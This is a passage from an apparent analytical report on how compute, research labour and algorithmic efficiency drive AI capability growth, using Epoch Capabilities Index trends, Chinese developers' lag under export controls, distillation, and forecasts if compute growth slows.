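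Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and making staff faster doesn't make the chips faster. If labour has a weight of one third in research and s is 1, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may be larger. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last six would have added almost 18%, which is above the threshold before allowing for compute.

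Anthropic didn't find that AI had doubled the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the company had observed, or about 40-fold if staff really were four times as productive. Redwood Research disputes that estimate and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough.

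The figures of 5 and 40 differ largely because of a disagreement about how much labour matters. At the growth rates given earlier, 5x a year for training compute and 3x for methods, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress while compute grew as before. If s is 1, this takes a 40-fold gain in labour when labour's weight is about 0.34, and a fivefold gain when it is about 0.77. Cunningham and colleagues explain that an input's weight should equal its share of spending if developers divide their budgets efficiently. The staff share given earlier for models such as GPT-4, 29–49%, is closer to Anthropic's position. However, those models are old, and making researchers faster may achieve more than adding the same amount of labour through extra people, because they can duplicate each other's work.

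A developer could measure s directly by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not help much in estimating s. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers would raise output by 33% if s were 0.5 and by 46% if it were 2, and few managers could estimate their progress that precisely. The answers would differ far more for ten times the researchers, but no manager has yet run a laboratory whose research staff grew tenfold without an increase in compute.

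## Capability growth as costs rose, 2023 to 2026

AI developers' spending and their models' capabilities both rose quickly between 2023 and 2026, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the models would have improved as fast on less money. Developers who had less compute than the leaders provide some evidence on that.

### A steady rise

Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 include these record holders on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

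| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record rose by about 13 points in the year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by about 12 in the year to September 2026. A straight line fitted to the record holders rises 14 points a year. The average from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 is almost 15 points a year, partly because that period ends on a new record. No model beat Fable 5 before September 2026, which left the record about two months behind the trend, but there was a longer lull after GPT-5 in 2025.

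Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that this faster growth began in April 2024 and that the acceleration was 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. According to its *Methodology*, the new version estimates a range of plausible scores for each model and reports the average. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%, because results near either end are weak evidence of ability. The calculation uses only benchmark results, so a model doesn't score higher just for being newer or more expensive. A day after the change, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed a trend of 14 points a year, though Epoch AI may not have recalculated it.

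A gain of ten points on the index, or about eight and a half months of progress, raises some benchmark scores much more than others. A model that goes from 140 to 150 should improve from 25% to 72% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Success at real work may not follow either pattern. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and no model met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the index.

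METR's time horizons also show fast growth, doubling about every four months on a straight-line fit, but they have become too imprecise to reveal a slowdown in 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers almost four doublings, or 15 months of progress at that rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that all four matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. For the period from early 2026, the ECI is therefore the better guide to whether progress has slowed.

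### Why both sides can claim the trend

The index rises by a constant 14 points each year, while the cost of a frontier training run multiplies by 3.5. If a run costs $500 million, the run that scores 14 points higher costs $1.75 billion, the next $6.1 billion and the one after that $21 billion. These trends support both the view that cost has not slowed progress and the view that progress depends on ever more money. The two views are compatible because funding has so far kept up with the rising cost.

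Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* takes the optimistic view that exponentially larger inputs can bring large advances. It mentions a study for Google DeepMind that looked for obstacles to continued scaling until 2030 and concluded that each could probably be overcome.

The two sides would expect different things if budgets stopped growing. A rough forecast follows from the growth identity in the first section, if one assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. With spending growing 3.5x a year, price-performance 1.49x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the part that doesn't come from extra spending is

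14 × (ln 1.49 + ln 3) ÷ (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 + ln 3) = 7.6 points a year.

Progress would thus continue at a little over half its recent speed. But researchers also need compute to find better methods. If a fixed budget held efficiency gains to 1.5x a year, the index would rise only about 4 points a year.

The assumption behind this forecast is doubtful. Training compute grew about 5x a year both before and after September 2024, but the index rose more than twice as fast after that date. Developers had learned to get more from their models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

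### Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers provide the closest test of what happens when compute is scarce. Every model to hold the record on the ECI since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These data begin after the controls did, so they can't show how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them.

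Compute differed far more than capability. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai put together, Epoch AI reports. Suppose that a follower has the same methods as the leaders but a tenth of their compute. If everyone's compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x, the follower reaches any given level of effective compute after a delay of

years = ln 10 ÷ ln(5 × 3) = 0.85,

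or about ten months. The measured average is somewhat shorter. On this reasoning, a tenfold shortage delays a developer without reducing its rate of progress, as long as the ratio stays at ten. If the ratio grew to 100, the delay would double.

Chinese models' lag behind the frontier has shown no clear trend so far. This comparison uses the date when the frontier trend line passed each Chinese model's score, because the record scores in the table rise in jumps. DeepSeek-R1 was about two months behind that line in January 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven months behind in December 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was five months behind in July 2026. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone is consistent with a lag of three to seven months.

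Estimates of the lag also depend on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leading models. Measuring from the release of the stronger one makes the lag too short, and measuring from the weaker one makes it too long. DeepSeek-R1's lag is one month by the first method and four by the second. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind the frontier, although the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. The same measurement problem may explain this mismatch. The true lag of open-weight models may be longer still, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

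A gap expressed as a percentage is even harder to interpret, because it can depend on where the scale's zero is set. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference, taken from Stanford University's AI Index, which seems negligible compared with a gap of seven months. Kimi K3 is also only 3% below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, but the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every score would turn the 3% into 2% without changing either model.

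The controls are an imperfect test because Chinese companies still get Western chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. They prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Otherwise they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, or $79,000 per H100 equivalent. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, would have cost roughly $25,000 per H100 equivalent at the typical $38 billion per gigawatt.

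China's own production won't soon replace the missing chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3x to 9x over the same period. Together, these give Nvidia a total compute lead of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If such sales went ahead and Chinese developers' lag then shrank, that would be better evidence that a shortage of compute had been holding them back.

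### Other developers with less compute, and some with more

The size of one training run is a poor measure of the resources behind a model. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier and had probably trained with more compute. OpenAI chose to train a smaller model that reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not do. This doesn't show that a developer can do without more compute, because OpenAI wasn't short of chips as Chinese developers were, and its spending on compute has been growing about 3x a year, according to Epoch AI.

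Comparing developers in mid-2026 is more informative. The lags below start from the date Epoch AI's frontier trend line passed each score, and each lag is uncertain by about two months either way.

| Developer | Best model by September 2026 | ECI | Months behind the trend at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 7 |
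| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 11 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 15 |

A lack of compute could explain why the smaller developers at the bottom of the table were behind, but it doesn't explain the results in the top half. Meta and xAI are among the five developers with the most compute, and xAI's parent company owns Colossus 2, yet both were at least as far behind as Moonshot and Alibaba. Plentiful compute evidently isn't enough to reach the frontier. It may still be necessary, since OpenAI and Anthropic, which held the record throughout 2026, both had far more of it than the smaller companies.

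### Following is cheaper than leading

A developer that trails others can learn from research they have already paid for. Epoch AI considered whether this could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Copying an idea is easier once someone has proved that it works. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But a company that learns a new method still has to train its own model, which may take three months, and the leaders keep improving theirs in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they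 can't be copying everything.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others move to richer companies, which can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leading companies can also read whatever their rivals publish. Epoch AI therefore doubts that staff moves and copying help followers much more than leaders.

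Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, does favour followers. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models that Alibaba had released. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
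| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models often do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks. Followers also need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, because another model's outputs don't fully replace trial and error.

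Leading AI developers can make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2.

These facts limit what one can infer from the followers' success. If Moonshot gets within five months of the frontier on a small budget, it has shown that catching up is cheap once other companies have spent the money. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been limited to the same budget, Moonshot would have had less to learn from, and the frontier might have moved more slowly.

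### How fast methods improve

The same difference between leading and following helps explain why estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so much. The figure of 3x a year used above is for methods at the frontier, and it is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* instead estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It groups models by capability and tracks the least training compute any model needed at each level. That requirement fell by a factor of 17 to 26 a year at three of the levels and by a factor of about 3,000 at another. After a commenter questioned two influential models, the author removed the disputed data and got an average of 44x.

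Such a calculation counts a small model distilled from a large one as an enormous efficiency gain, because it leaves out the large model's training compute. The size of the gain also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's comparison, distillation from R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA, but by a factor of a hundred or more on the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives other evidence of fast catching up, reporting that frontier performance becomes available on a consumer graphics chip within a year.

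The lag of Chinese models offers a rough check on these numbers. If g is the yearly improvement in methods available to a follower, and its compute grows 5x a year like everyone else's, then

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ (ln 5 + ln g).

If the compute gap is tenfold, the lag would be ten months with a g of 3 and five months with a g of 60, so the measured lag of seven months implies a g of about 10. The same lag implies a g of only about 3 if the gap is fivefold, and about 34 if it is 20-fold. Nobody knows the gap well enough to choose between these values of g.

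Neither 10x nor 60x describes how fast the frontier would advance without more compute. Many improvements help only in large models (see the previous section). One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. If the largest training runs stopped growing, developers would lose part of the benefit from new ideas of this kind.

### If compute grew more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) turns this dependence into a forecast. It assumes that the growth of the time horizon stays proportional to the growth of compute:

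future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

The paper estimated the past rates from OpenAI's models. For the future, it used OpenAI's projections of compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. The delays were longer for longer tasks, and longer when models had to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. Models would reach the easier milestones while compute was still growing fast, but much of the progress toward the harder ones would happen after growth had slowed.

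For illustration, suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months while compute grows 5x a year, and compute growth then falls to 2x a year. A working month is about 167 hours.

| | Doubling time | From 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 5x | 4 months | 15 months |
| Compute grows 2x, methods still improve 3x | 6 months | 23 months |
| Compute grows 2x, all progress slows in proportion | 9 months | 35 months |

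The last row follows the paper's assumption, under which progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The middle row treats the discovery of better methods as independent of compute, which is too optimistic, since Epoch AI expects that researchers would find them harder to discover with fewer or smaller experiments. The delay in this example is therefore probably between 8 and 20 months.

A future slowdown in the record could also have causes unrelated to cost. In 2026 developers paused some of their training and attributed the pauses to safety and security, not to a lack of money or chips. A month without any progress would leave the ECI little more than one point below its trend, which is too small a gap to detect when the range for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. A much longer pause could slow the trend, and any estimate of the effect of cost would have to account for it.
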